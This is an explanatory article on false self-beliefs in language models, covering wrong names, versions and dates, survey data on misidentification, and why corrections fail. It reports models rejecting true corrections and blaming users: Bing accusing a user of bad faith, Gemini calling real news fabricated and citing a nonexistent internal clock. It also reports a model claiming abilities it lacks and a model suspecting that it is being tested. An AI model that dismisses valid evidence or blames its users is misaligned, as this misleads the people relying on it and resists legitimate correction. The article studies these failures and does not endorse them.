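# Why telling a language model it is wrong about itself often fails

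## What a false self-belief is in a language model

A language model is a program that produces text by predicting what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models trained to answer as assistants. They can state a great deal about the world but are sometimes wrong about themselves. For example, they may name another company as their maker, give an older version number, or reason as if it were still an earlier year. Some drop the error as soon as a user points it out, while others dispute the correction.

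*Some models don't identify with their official name*, a March 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, describes an exchange with Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Kimi had identified itself as a different model. Asked what it would say if told its real name, it answered, "My identity isn't a belief I hold that could be changed by persuasion," and added that its identity was a property of its weights, training data and architecture. This is roughly right as a general statement. Kimi was wrong only about which weights it had, and it could have used the same argument equally well to defend the true answer.

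Other models reacted differently to the same question. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 was skeptical in one run, but in another it wrote that it would "have to take that seriously" because it could not inspect its own weights. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 Plus immediately gave up a claim to be Google's model. These are only a handful of responses to a hypothetical question, so they show that both outcomes happen but provide little evidence of how often.

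"Self-belief" here means what a model consistently says, and reasons from, about its own name, maker, version, date of operation or abilities. The term leaves open whether models believe anything, because we can ask why their answers change or fail to change either way. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) readily ascribe beliefs to the Assistant, the character whose lines the model predicts, but call it fraught to ascribe them to the model itself.

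A model's wrong answer about itself reflects a false self-belief only if the model gives it consistently. *Who do LLMs self identify as* tested 190 models and found that the median model misnamed itself in under 1% of answers. When Kimi K2 and K2.5 gave a wrong name, it was Claude about 95 to 100% of the time, while Perceptron Mk1's wrong answers were spread over more than a dozen names. All three models showed misidentification, which means naming oneself as a different model or as the product of a different maker. But Perceptron Mk1 has no settled answer, so it has no particular false self-belief to correct.

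### Where the answer to "who are you?" comes from

Training starts with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of documents. To do this well, it has to imitate many kinds of speakers, from forum users to characters in novels. *On the functional self of LLMs*, a research agenda on LessWrong, points out that a model at this stage has no reason to identify with any of them.

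Developers then train the model further on dialogues between a user and an "Assistant", adjusting it until the Assistant's replies are the kind they want. During this stage, called post-training, the model acquires a default answer about itself if the dialogues contain one. Otherwise, it falls back on whatever assistant its pretraining text makes most likely. One commenter on the LessWrong post about official names reported that models trained only on pre-2022 text, with no name in their dialogues, will claim to be Siri or Alexa. Once ChatGPT was famous, later assistants from other companies began calling themselves ChatGPT. *The Artificial Self*, a March 2026 paper by Douglas, Kulveit and colleagues, attributes that habit to models having to infer how an assistant behaves from human defaults, fiction about AI and the outputs of earlier models.

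Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, can transfer a name along with skills. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, has accused three Chinese developers, Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax, of harvesting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through some 24,000 accounts. But a wrong name does not prove distillation. When the survey asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Chinese which company developed it, the model answered DeepSeek, and hardly anyone thinks Anthropic trained it on DeepSeek's outputs.

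The system prompt is text that the deployer (the company or person who puts the model into a product) places before the conversation, and the user usually does not see it. Mammouth, a service whose customers kept asking why GPT-4o called itself GPT-3.5, explains in its *Model versions (FAQ)* that models have no information about their version or the date. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore supply such facts in their own apps, and the Anthropic prompt that Mammouth quotes opens with the assistant's name, its maker and the current date. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reports that models that identified themselves clearly in their web interfaces gave confused answers without such a prompt, when the researchers reached them through the API, the connection that programmers use. The API version of GPT-4o did worst when the researchers asked which version of Claude it was.

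A system prompt can also tell a model to resist correction. In July 2025, after Grok had given its surname as Hitler based on web searches, its maker xAI added an instruction to distrust outside sources about Grok and "represent the identity you already know" (Willison, 2025). This instruction is sensible when the identity is right, but it would protect a wrong one equally well.

The conversation so far comes last, and it includes the user's hints and the model's own earlier replies. According to *The Artificial Self*, many models simply follow these cues.

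### Why a correction does not outlast the conversation

Pretraining and post-training change the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. The system prompt and the conversation are context, the text the model processes to produce one reply, and they don't change the weights. An in-context correction is a statement or piece of evidence in that text that contradicts a self-belief. It can change the reply, sometimes completely.

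Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* explains that the service is stateless by default, so the customer's program must send the full conversation with every request. The model has no other record of what it said earlier, and the program can write the model's earlier replies itself. An optional feature, still in beta, lets Anthropic's servers hold the conversation instead, but the stored conversation expires five minutes after its last request. Products that seem to remember a user from week to week store text and insert it into later prompts, so a remembered correction is still text in the model's context.

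Models that keep learning while in use are still a research goal. Sequoia Capital's October 2026 interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* introduces Oak Lab, a new company whose founders want to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience.

A user who convinces the model that it is wrong about itself corrects it only for that conversation, and the next user will encounter the same false self-belief. Even within the conversation, the correction may not hold, because the weights still favor the old answer and the transcript may already contain the model's own false claim. Marks and colleagues note that once an Assistant's reply opens by complying with a request, the model tends to keep complying, because the opening is evidence about what the Assistant character is like. An earlier "I am Claude" plausibly has a similar effect, though they do not test this.

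### Name, version, date and abilities

Name and maker are the most conspicuous self-beliefs, but a model can get both right and still be wrong about its version. A programmer's post on the LangChain forum, *Why are LLMs misidentifying themselves?*, shows Claude Haiku 4.5 identifying its maker correctly but introducing itself as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with knowledge up to April 2024.

Asking a language model what year it is means asking when it is running, which is a question about its own situation. The model has no clock. Its maker releases it months after its training text ends, and customers may use it for years after that. Training can change the model's answer about the date, just as it can change the name it gives itself. Marks and colleagues discuss a model that said the United States has 38 states after researchers trained it to use archaic names for birds. They interpret this to mean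 that the training raised the probability the model assigns to its Assistant living in the 19th century.

*Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it*, a July 2026 experiment on seven models, used a single line in the system prompt to assign each model another model's identity. The models changed their stated knowledge cutoff to match the assigned name, although their knowledge had not changed.

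Beliefs about abilities go wrong in both directions. OpenAI's o3 has described running code on its own MacBook Pro, and a Claude model in charge of a vending business told a customer that it would deliver products in person, in a navy blazer and red tie. Understatement is less comic and probably more of a nuisance. In *How can I know what model I'm actually using?*, a user of Google's coding tool Antigravity reported that a model labeled Claude said it did not know the result of the 2024 US election, then gave the electoral vote count correctly in the same response. (The user was not sure which model was really answering.)

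### Four tests of a correction

People who say that a correction "worked" may mean any of four things.

1. Agreement: the model accepts the correction in the turn where it receives it.
2. Retention: it keeps to the correction later in the same conversation.
3. Indirect use: it reasons from the correction in tasks that never mention it. A model that has accepted that the year is 2026 should use 2026 when it works out the age of someone born in 1990.
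4. Challenge: it holds to the correction when somebody disputes it.

A model's agreement with a correction is weak evidence that its belief about itself has changed. Qwen3.5 Plus began its reply with "You're absolutely right", but assistants also say that to be polite. A correct answer to a direct question doesn't show much either. Krishna and Jain (2026) expected models to do adequately when asked outright who they are, so in *STEMMA* they hid the question inside stories, images and unrelated tasks. Across 16 models, the share of conversations in which a model plainly claimed a wrong identity ranged from 0 to 82%. The study did not test corrections, but a right answer given after a correction deserves no more trust than one given without it.

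Indirect use of a claim is stronger evidence of belief. The identity-swap experiment gives an example, although the "correction" in it was false. GLM 5.2, a Chinese model, gave uncensored answers to 17% of questions on topics politically sensitive in China, and to 85% when told it was Claude. Describing its developer as a Western lab had much the same effect, so the model was apparently drawing a conclusion from its supposed origin. Moonshot's Kimi K3, by contrast, wrote in nearly the same style whether or not the prompt called it Claude.

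A change in behavior does not by itself show that a model holds a false belief about itself. When a test scenario rewarded lying, GLM lied 63 to 69% of the time with an empty system prompt and 22% of the time when the prompt identified it as Claude. But any assistant identity, including GLM's own, lowered the rate to between 20 and 40%, and a prompt containing only the date lowered it to 43%, so most of the improvement came from having a prompt at all rather than from the name Claude.

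The challenge test is in tension with the others because it requires firmness, which is what made the false self-belief a problem. A deployer wants a model that gives up the old answer easily but keeps the new one when challenged. Researchers who deliberately train false claims into models use the term "belief depth" to cover indirect use, challenge and measurements of the model's internals.

### Whether a different name is an error

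Some researchers object to calling any of this "confusion". The LessWrong post that quotes Kimi K2 Thinking warns against the word because a persona that transfers easily between models arguably has a valid claim to its name wherever it runs. *The Artificial Self* argues more fully that when an AI says "I", the word could refer to the weights, a character, a single conversation, the model together with its tools and memory, a lineage of successive versions, or all the copies now running. Several of these meanings are coherent. If "I" means the character, then "I am Claude" might be true even when the character runs on Moonshot's hardware.

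This is a fair point about names, and deployers rely on it whenever they give a model a product name. It applies much less to the other self-beliefs. Which weights are running is a fact that outsiders can check without asking the model who it is. *Forty Questions* (2026) collects one-word answers to prompts such as "Name a fruit" and compares them with the usual answers of known models. Forty answers identify the right model among 94 in 92.5% of cases. The date is also a fact, and so is the maker, although a determined defender could say that Anthropic made the character. But a customer who asks who made the model usually wants to know whose system is handling the text.

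The character reading can also be tested, and it fits Kimi K3 poorly. In the deception scenarios of the identity-swap experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 used a characteristic preface, such as "I want to be direct with you", in 88% of responses. Kimi K3 used it in 11%, with or without the name Claude. Kimi K3 resembled Claude on safety measures, but it also resembled GPT-5.2. So when Kimi K3 called itself Claude, it was not reporting a character that behaved distinctively like Claude.

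A false self-description can persist in a language model even if it contradicts itself. *The Artificial Self* finds that models generally prefer coherent identities, but a follow-up, *Incoherent AI identities can also be stable*, repeated a version of that test with logical contradictions planted in the identity descriptions and found that these can be stable too. How firmly a model keeps to a self-description is therefore poor evidence that the description is true, or even that it makes sense.

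### Stubborn and suggestible at once

Language models often accept false claims about themselves, so stubbornness doesn't explain why they reject corrections. In the identity-swap experiment, each model was given a false identity in one line of text, and in 29 of 38 pairings of model and identity, the model claimed that identity in 90 to 100% of runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted "you are Kimi" ten times out of ten. In the 190-model sweep, many models also said yes to the leading question "Are you Qwen?"

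This suggestibility has odd exceptions. Almost no model in that sweep agreed that it was Mistral or Llama. Several models in the swap experiment refused to say they were ChatGPT, probably because their makers had specifically trained them not to. GLM 5.2 gave its own name in all ten unprompted runs of that experiment, but it has also insisted to a user that it was Claude.

With no system prompt, Kimi K3 called itself Claude in four out of ten runs. When instructed that it was Claude, it complied in only five out of ten, which made it the model most resistant to an assigned identity. The samples are small, and the unprompted claims had disappeared three days later, apparently because Moonshot had changed something. Still, a general level of stubbornness doesn't explain why a model would use a name unprompted but often reject it when instructed to use it. Resistance seems to depend on the particular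 claim and setting, and the same model can keep one name through every challenge yet adopt another after a one-sentence instruction.

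## Surveys of what models say they are

Most language models get their own name right most of the time. In the sweep of 190 models mentioned earlier, about 8% of all answers gave a wrong name. About 60% of the models made this mistake at least once, but the median model made it in under 1% of its answers, so a fairly small group of models produced most of the errors.

The sweep used eight short questions, such as "Who are you?" and "Introduce yourself", in English, Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Russian, French, Spanish and Vietnamese. It sampled each question five times per language with no system prompt, for 320 answers per model. GPT-4o mini then extracted the name or maker from each answer. Only a name from a different family of models counted as wrong, so a Claude model that named the wrong version of Claude would have passed.

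The 60% figure is less alarming than it sounds, because even a model that rarely errs is likely to do so at least once if asked enough times. A model that errs in one answer out of 200 has about an 80% chance of at least one error in 320 answers, but only about a 25% chance in 56. *Some models don't identify with their official name* describes an earlier sweep of 102 models, with 56 requests per model, in English and Chinese only. The post gives two counts of the models that named another model at least once, 36 in the introduction and 38 in the results. The second is probably right, because the post also counts 64 models that always gave their official name, which leaves 38. Either way, the share is a little over a third, and the later sweep's additional questions and languages could account for much of the difference from 60%.

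The earlier sweep also covered the reasoning that some models write before they answer. DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale had the highest rate of wrong names, 77%, followed by Kimi K2.5 at 39% and Step 3.5 Flash at 27%. When asked who it was, DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale used the wrong name while planning its reply, reasoning that "As ChatGPT" it should give a polite, informative answer.

A newer survey, *Data Explorer*, comes from ZenMux, a company that sells access to many models through one connection. It covers 48 models in ten languages, and 8.2% of its 50,700 answers named a company other than the model's maker. The newest Claude, Gemini and Kimi models in the survey were right every time.

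Models are much worse at giving their exact names. In *CAPTA*, Yan, Huang and Duan (2026) asked 25 models "What model are you?" ten times each, and only 8% of the answers gave the exact model. Another 44% gave just the maker or family, 10% named the wrong model from the right company, and 25% named another company's model. *Know Thyself?* (2025) attributes models' trouble with exact names to their knowledge cutoffs, which makes sense because a model's training text mostly predates its release.

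### Hidden prompts and unreliable providers

Both sweeps queried their models mainly through OpenRouter, a service that passes each request to one of several providers. A provider can insert its own text before the user's message. If that text includes "You are Grok", a correct answer is no evidence of the model's trained knowledge, meaning what it can answer from its weights alone.

The 190-model sweep screened for this by sending the message "hi" and counting the tokens (word fragments) in the input. With the standard formatting, "hi" should come to ten tokens or fewer, and a higher count means that someone has added text. Of 238 models on OpenRouter, 180 had at least one provider that passed. The sweep used only a passing provider for each of these models, with automatic rerouting switched off, and ran ten more models on its own hardware or through other hosts. The 102-model sweep had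 excluded 25 models for the same reason, including Grok 4 and several from MiniMax.

This screen misses unbilled text. When *Forty Questions* asked models for the date without a system prompt, GPT-5.5 and four others gave it correctly, although OpenRouter billed for only 11 or 12 tokens, roughly the length of the question. The models must have received the date some other way, and could presumably receive a name the same way.

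A model that contradicts its provider about its identity is sometimes right. The same audit found an endpoint sold as Llama 4 Maverick that called itself Gemma 4. Its one-word answers and token counts both matched Gemma 4, so it had identified itself correctly, but a survey would have marked its answer wrong. Such cases are uncommon (92 of the 96 endpoints matched the model they were sold as), but they are a reason not to rely on one striking result. In the test by Yan and colleagues, which assumed that the model named in the API request was the one that answered, Claude Sonnet 5 called itself GPT-5 in all ten answers, and DeepSeek V4 Flash called itself GPT-4o mini in all ten. In the survey by ZenMux, the same DeepSeek model identified itself correctly 96.6% of the time, so something about the serving or the questions must have differed.

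Hidden text can also make a model seem better at identifying itself than it is. When Yan and colleagues asked models what they were, MiniMax M3 was one of only two that gave their exact name every time. But *Forty Questions* found that a one-line question to MiniMax M3 used 181 tokens, against 12 for GPT-4o. The extra tokens may have come from a hidden prompt that included the model's name.

Misidentification rates can differ even among providers that pass the screen. The 190-model sweep tested Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 through several of them. Anthropic's own API, OpenRouter's route to Anthropic and Amazon Bedrock gave about the same rates. On Google Vertex, Opus 4.8 misnamed itself significantly more often, while Sonnet 4.6 did so less often, though that difference could easily be chance. Nobody has explained the Opus result, but it means that a misidentification rate describes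 a model as served by one provider, so a deployer who switches providers should measure the rate again.

### One wrong name or many

An overall error rate doesn't show whether a model keeps giving the same wrong name, which is what matters most for correction. Perceptron Mk1, the model with no settled answer, misnamed itself in 88% of its answers in the 190-model sweep, and its most common wrong name made up less than half of them. When they were wrong, Kimi K2-0905 named Claude as consistently as K2 and K2.5 did, and the OLMo Instruct models consistently named ChatGPT. Only a model that keeps giving one wrong name seems to hold a belief that a correction would have to overcome.

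ZenMux's figures show the same split among more recent models. The first two columns of numbers below are shares of all answers. The last is the share of answers naming a wrong maker that gave the most common one.

| Model | Correct | Most common wrong maker | Share of wrong makers named |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 8.4% | OpenAI, 77.1% | over 99% |
| GLM-5.1 | 64.2% | Google, 25.0% | 97% |
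| LongCat 2.5 Preview | 9.8% | Anthropic, 41.2% | 53% |
| Tencent hy3-preview | 32.2% | Anthropic, 29.2% | 44% |

DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is the clearest candidate for a model with a settled false belief about itself. LongCat is wrong roughly as often, but it named more than 40 different makers, including Ford and Zoom.

The last column is not enough on its own. GLM-5.1's wrong answers are nearly always Google, but it gives the right answer more than twice as often. Kimi K2.5's wrong answers also agree with one another, but it named another model only 39% of the time in the 102-model sweep. Such a model has two competing answers, and a correction might only need to make it favor the right one, which it already gives some of the time. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash rarely gives the right answer to begin with.

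### Leading questions

The 190-model sweep also included the question "Are you X?" in English and Chinese, with ten real names in place of X, excluding the model's own family. A yes could mean that the model leans toward that name, or only that it tends to agree with whatever a user suggests. The sweep therefore included three invented names, Meridian-4, Solace and Cobalt. Because these names are invented, the rate of yes answers to them measures the model's tendency to agree, and only a higher rate for a real name suggests that the model leans toward that name.

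Models most widely accepted the claim that they were Qwen, followed by Claude, ChatGPT and DeepSeek. They almost never agreed that they were Mistral or Llama, which rules out a general habit of saying yes. Both names are common in text about AI, which suggests that fame is not the whole explanation either. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* also found that some models were easier to convince that they were Claude, and suggests that they might accept the name because they rate Claude highly. This is speculation, but it would explain why models accept some names more readily than others.

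A model's "yes" to a leading question about what it is is weak evidence of what it believes. The model has not yet named itself in that conversation, so agreeing doesn't contradict an earlier answer.

### Indirect questions

For STEMMA, Krishna and Jain wrote 12 indirect prompts about a model's identity. One is about how a museum label for the model would read in 50 years, and another is "which company built you?" written as a logical formula. They ran each prompt ten times on 16 models, except that text-only models skipped the three prompts with images. If a model avoided the question, an automated questioner followed up as many as three times, more bluntly each time. A judge model then classified the whole conversation by whether the model had named itself correctly, made a wrong claim in the first person, made a wrong claim while hedging or role-playing, or avoided the question.

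When only plain first-person claims are counted, MiniMax-M2.5 misidentified itself in 82% of conversations and Grok 4.1 Fast in none. The rate was much lower for newer versions from the same company, falling from 61% for Kimi K2.5 to 11% for Kimi K2.6, and from 74% for Qwen 3.5-Plus to 14% for Qwen 3.6-Plus.

These rates depend heavily on the prompt. Qwen3.5-Plus gave a wrong identity in one of ten conversations when a user asked which model it was in order to manage a subscription, but in all ten with the logical formula prompt. Xiaomi's MiMo-v2.5 got the subscription question wrong every time and never made a wrong claim with the museum label prompt. Each prompt brings in its own associations, so indirect questions don't simply reveal a model's underlying beliefs about its identity. Some prompts invite invention. One casts the user as a detective in a film who must point at the organization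 responsible, and Kimi K2.5 named a wrong company in eight of those ten conversations, always as part of the story or with a hedge.

Krishna and Jain checked some of the judge's verdicts by hand and found that it distinguished direct from hedged claims inconsistently. The headline rates depend on that distinction, but Qwen improves either way. Its rate still falls from 92% to about 16% when hedged and role-played claims are also counted.

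### Why models give the wrong name

One explanation is the fallback described earlier, in which a model with no trained name of its own uses ChatGPT as its template for an assistant. This fits the ZenMux data, where other companies' models most often claim to be OpenAI's, with Anthropic's second. *Just Ask* (2026) also found that 11 of 41 models claimed a different developer, most often OpenAI. Models also lean toward famous names when they guess who wrote a text. *Know Thyself?* reports that they favor GPT and Claude, probably because they associate good writing with a few leading families. But a shared template does not explain why Kimi misidentifies itself as Claude and OLMo as ChatGPT, since developers train on broadly similar public text, which should push their models toward similar names.

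Distillation predicts that kind of specificity. If a developer trained its model on Claude's answers, the model should wrongly call itself Claude, others in its family should do the same, and they should share other habits of Claude's. The Kimi K2 models fit the first two predictions. The third is less well supported, at least for their successor, Kimi K3, which did not behave distinctively like Claude in the identity-swap experiment. A model can also learn another model's name without deliberate distillation. When iFlytek's Spark model appeared to say that OpenAI had developed it, the company blamed public training datasets that contained OpenAI material.

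*I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (Li, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) examined whether such errors were signs of copying in an earlier generation of models. Li and colleagues asked 27 models up to 77 questions each and found that seven misdescribed their identity or origin. They then compared the models' outputs on measures such as how often each part of speech appeared. Versions of the same model resembled each other, but the confused models differed from one another, so Li and colleagues concluded that the errors were hallucinations rather than signs of copying. This is good evidence against the suspicion that a company had relabelled somebody else's model, but much weaker evidence against distillation, because a model can pick up a name from a modest number of another model's answers and still write differently overall.

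The language of the question also affects which name a model gives. If language acts as a cue, a model should give different names in different languages, and each name should be common in that language's text. Claude Opus 4.8 fits this prediction well. In the 190-model sweep, it misnamed itself only in Chinese. In ZenMux's survey, it named itself correctly 99% of the time in traditional Chinese but 67% of the time in simplified Chinese, the script of mainland China. When it was wrong, it usually called itself DeepSeek. Tencent's hy3-preview showed the reverse pattern, naming itself correctly 98% of the time in simplified Chinese and 1% of the time in French, probably because its developers taught it its name mostly in Chinese.

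That points to weak identity training, where the developer gave the model too few examples of its own name, or too narrow a range of them. If so, errors should appear when a question is unlike the training examples, and should shrink quickly once the developer adds better ones. The falls in errors for Kimi and Qwen fit this explanation, as does Spark, which by 2024 answered every identity question with the same correct introduction. Accuracy can also drop from one release to the next. DeepSeek V4 Flash was right 96.6% of the time, but V4.1 Flash was right only 8.4% of the time. ChatGPT did not become much more famous between the two releases, so a change in how DeepSeek trained or served the model is a more likely cause.

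Whether a model makes the mistake depends on how weak its identity training is, while the template, distillation and language influence which name it gives. The surveys can't measure how much each factor contributes because most developers don't publish their training data. For this reason, Krishna and Jain call their own findings correlational.

### Nobody disputed the answers

Surveys record a model's first answer but rarely how it responds when someone contradicts it. STEMMA used follow-up questions to press models for clearer answers, but didn't tell them they were wrong. The 102-model sweep asked about the model's real name only as a hypothetical.

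Suppose two models both call themselves ChatGPT in every answer. One learned the name from thousands of training examples, while the other is only guessing the most likely assistant and would drop the name at the first hint that it was wrong. A survey would get the same result for both, because it measures which answer a model prefers when nothing in the context bears on the question, not how much evidence it takes to change that answer. A reader of the 102-model post suggested planting a wrong name in the model's first reply and then running the whole questionnaire, which would at least show whether the model keeps repeating an error once it appears in its own replies. Variengien's December 2026 tests, covered later, also correct the model.

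Li and colleagues repeat an old report about Google's Bard that is the closest thing to a challenge in the survey literature. Asked in Chinese, Bard said that Baidu had developed it and denied that Google had. When the user repeated the question in English, Bard still said Baidu. If the language of the question alone had caused the error, switching to English should have helped. Bard's earlier answers were probably still in the conversation, and they may have influenced its reply more than the language did.

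## Reports of models that argued with the correction

Most of the evidence on how models respond when someone contradicts them comes from users who posted their arguments with a model. In June 2026, GLM 5.2 insisted to a user that it was Claude and rejected the user's correction. It agreed to read the local configuration file, where this kind of software normally records which model it is calling, and then accepted the correction. The file was an odd thing to trust over the user, since anyone trying to deceive the model could have edited the file in seconds.

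Another user then repeated the question without a system prompt, and GLM 5.2 mostly answered that it did not know what it was. It also never called itself Claude in the unprompted runs of the identity-swap experiment. The first user's software may therefore have supplied the name Claude in hidden text. In that case, the model was defending something it had just read, and deleting that text would fix the error. This fix would not be available if the name came from training.

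### Gemini 3 and the year 2025

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, got access to Google's Gemini 3 a day before its release in November 2025. The model's pretraining data stopped in 2024, and it responded as if the year were still 2024. Karpathy told it that the date was November 17, 2025. According to a TechCrunch story reprinted by BusinessGhana, Gemini replied that this was a trick. When he offered press stories, pictures and search results as proof, it called them AI-generated fakes and described the "dead giveaways". Karpathy wrote in his original thread on X that it also gave reasons for calling real Wikipedia entries fabrications.

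The argument ended when Karpathy realized he had forgotten to turn on the Google Search tool. Once it could search, Gemini confirmed the headlines he had shown it and wrote, "My internal clock was wrong." It apologized for "gaslighting" him, then read more news on its own and expressed amazement that Nvidia was worth $4.54 trillion.

Gemini had rejected these headlines when a user supplied them and accepted them when it found them itself. This is about as close to a controlled comparison as any of these incidents gets, but turning on the search tool changed other things too. Gemini could now run follow-up searches, and a search tool usually adds instructions to the context. Karpathy also suspected that he had an early version with an outdated system prompt. If that prompt gave an old date, Gemini was following its deployer's prompt over the claims of a user it could not verify, which is usually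 what developers want.

Gemini had some reason to call the article a forgery. Nearly everything dated late 2025 in its training text must have been a forecast, fiction or a typing error, so a news article from November 2025 would seem to belong in the same category. More articles won't help much, because the model can explain each of them in the same way.

### Treating the present as a hypothetical

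Other users found that Gemini 3 could doubt the date even when its system prompt stated it correctly, and even when it could search. A newsletter writer who used it to edit articles about recent AI news read the reasoning it produced before answering. The system prompt gave the date as November 18, 2025, but Gemini concluded that this was in the future and that it should treat the newsletter as fiction. It then returned sensible edits, and its answer gave no sign that it was treating the articles as fiction.

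The habit persisted in February 2026. Asked who led the US Department of War, Gemini correctly named Pete Hegseth, but in its reasoning it described the search results as a likely alternate reality or satire because they were dated 2026. While answering another question, it treated the deployer's correction, a prompt that set the current date to February 12, 2026, as further evidence that it was being tested.

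These cases weaken the lesson people might draw from Karpathy's story. A search gives the model new text, but the model still has to classify that text. Some users suspect that Google trained Gemini 3 so heavily on test-like tasks that it came to treat every situation as a possible test. That would explain why it treated search results as suspect, though nobody outside Google can check whether it is true.

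The final answers showed little wrong, and for many purposes a right answer reached through a strange hypothetical is good enough. But reasoning this way takes extra time and tokens, and it can fail when the model has no current information to copy from. A user of Google's coding tool Antigravity describes such a failure in *Gemini Pro in Antigravity thinks 2026 is in the future*. Gemini offered to add references to the user's website, but every link it supplied led to a missing page. It then explained why it thought 2026 was in the future. The Gemini web app gave the same user several current links. The user guessed that Google had trained the coding model differently, but a difference in search tools would explain the results just as well.

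### Apologizing and repeating the error

An earlier Gemini model disagreed more openly. In *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024* (2025), a post on Google's developer forum, a user noticed that the model's reasoning called dates in 2025 "far in the future" and blamed the clock on the user's machine. The user quoted this remark back and asked what day the model thought it was. Gemini replied, "You are absolutely right! My apologies." It then said that April 3, 2025 was only about a year away, so not *far* in the future.

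Gemini retracted only the word "far". It still assumed that the year was 2024, which was the only error in the original remark, and it reasoned from that assumption in the next sentence. In this kind of failure, the model concedes that it made a mistake but keeps using the belief that the correction was about. In fairness, the user had not yet said what the date was.

The user then wrote, "Actually today is April 3, 2025." In its reasoning, Gemini compared this with what it called its internal clock and listed possible explanations: the user had made a typo (which it rated most likely), sincerely believed that it was 2025, was testing the model, or had a computer set to the wrong year. It did not list the possibility that it was wrong itself. It told the user that, by its "internal system clock and calendar data", the date was April 3, 2024, and suggested getting on with the script they had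 been debugging, leaving the dispute unresolved.

Another forum user pointed out that no such clock exists. Gemini had treated an assumption from its training text as a clock reading, which it could then cite against the user's calendar. This makes the false belief about the date harder to correct, because it now rests on a false belief about the model's abilities.

Several people replied that they had seen the same thing. One had shown Gemini a picture from a security camera. When Gemini objected to the year, the user played along until it agreed that the user was from the future. Gemini accepted all the evidence but still insisted that it was April 2024, and concluded that the user was somehow sending information back from 2025.

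Replies in the thread also suggest a mundane reason why only some users ran into the problem. Gemini's web app gave the right date, while AI Studio, Google's site for developers, did not. One person explained that the models in AI Studio have no tools unless the user enables them, so they cannot look up the date. Others insisted that AI Studio had given the right date a few days before. If they were right, Google had changed something around the model, and the trained belief had been there all along but did not show while the model had access to the correct date.

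### Bing in 2023

The most famous dispute of this kind dates from February 2023, a week after Microsoft announced a version of its Bing search engine with a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology. A Reddit user called Curious_Evolver asked it where the new *Avatar* film was showing. The programmer Simon Willison reproduces much of the conversation from the Reddit post in *Bing* (2023). He considered whether the screenshots were a prank but thought they were genuine, because they resembled other people's exchanges with Bing and the poster's history looked normal. When Fortune showed Microsoft the responses, a spokesperson neither confirmed nor denied that they were genuine, but said the company expected mistakes during the preview (Pringle, 2023, *Microsoft’s ChatGPT-powered Bing is getting ‘unhinged’ and argumentative, some users say*).

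Bing first gave the correct date, February 12, 2023, but said the film was not out yet because its release date, December 16, 2022, was still in the future. The user pointed out that 2022 could not be in the future if it was already 2023. Bing agreed, resolved the contradiction by changing the current year to 2022, and apologized for having said 2023.

Pointing out an inconsistency does not tell a model which statement to drop. The user showed Bing that two of its statements could not both be true, and Bing gave up the true one. According to a leaked copy of its system prompt, Bing's internal knowledge ended sometime in 2021, so it had probably learned about the film as an upcoming release.

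After that, Bing explained away everything the user offered. When the user said their phone showed 2023, Bing said the phone might have the wrong settings or a virus. When the user insisted, Bing said they were confused or joking, and eventually accused them of acting in bad faith. Bing offered to show evidence that it was 2022, but the part of the argument that Willison quotes includes no search. It ended by asking the user to admit the mistake and apologize, change the subject, or start again "with a better attitude".

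In another exchange from the same days, Bing quickly gave up a false belief about itself. It told a user that it could remember their previous conversation and offered to recall it, but produced an empty box. When the user pointed this out, Bing said that something must have gone wrong with its memory. The user then explained that it was "incapable of remembering anything between sessions", and it replied, "I see. That's how I was designed." It lamented this at some length but did not dispute it. Bing's own attempt had visibly failed before anyone told it why, whereas in the argument about the date it had only the user's word and the user's phone as evidence. The two beliefs also differed in other ways, so the contrast is only suggestive.

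Engadget's *Microsoft explains Bing's bizarre AI chat behavior* quotes Microsoft as saying that sessions of 15 or more questions could make Bing repetitive or provoke unhelpful answers, and that the model sometimes reflected the tone of the questions. Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* announced a limit of five exchanges per session and fifty per day. Length may well explain how the argument escalated, but not how it started, since Bing changed the year within the first few messages. The tone explanation fits only partly. Bing echoed the user's "trust me on this one", but the user was fairly patient throughout and at one point asked why Bing sounded aggressive. A five-exchange limit would have ended the argument sooner without correcting the date.

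### DeepSeek V3 did not change its mind

One journalist found DeepSeek V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, calling itself ChatGPT. When a colleague asked about this, the model gave the right name straight away. No one had corrected it, so its answer is not an example of a successful correction to contrast with these cases.

TechRadar's *DeepSeek just insisted it's ChatGPT* reports that when an editor asked DeepSeek whether it was smarter than Gemini, it referred to "me (which is ChatGPT)" while working out its answer. A different editor asked, "Are you ChatGPT?", and it said no, it was DeepSeek-V3. The second editor asked in a separate conversation, so the model had no earlier claim to take back.

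It also gave different answers to the same question. The AI researcher Lucas Beyer sampled eight answers on December 27, 2024, and in a post that Neowin's *DeepSeek-V3 has a problem* reproduces, reported that five claimed to be ChatGPT and three DeepSeek V3. With a split like that, two editors could easily get different names by luck. (Eight answers don't pin the rate down, either. They are compatible with a true rate of wrong answers anywhere from about a quarter to nine in ten.)

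*Why DeepSeek's new AI model thinks it's ChatGPT*, a TechCrunch story reprinted by EMEA Tribune, describes the closest thing to a challenge, and in it the model kept to its false claim. When asked to elaborate on its claim to be ChatGPT, DeepSeek V3 insisted that it was a version of GPT-4 from 2023. When asked how to use DeepSeek's API, it gave instructions for OpenAI's. It seems to have answered as if it were ChatGPT, although it may simply have seen far more instructions for OpenAI's API than for any other. The request to elaborate also didn't tell the model that it was wrong, and a model that has just called itself ChatGPT will tend to supply details that fit.

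### Who gets the blame

In the disputes about the date, the models blamed the user or the user's equipment before questioning their own belief. Bing first blamed the user's phone, then questioned the user's motives. Gemini 2.5 first attributed the discrepancy to a typo, and Gemini 3 immediately attributed it to forgery. In belief revision logic, covered in the next section, faulting the source is one way to restore consistency, because a correction conflicts with the old belief only if its source is reliable.

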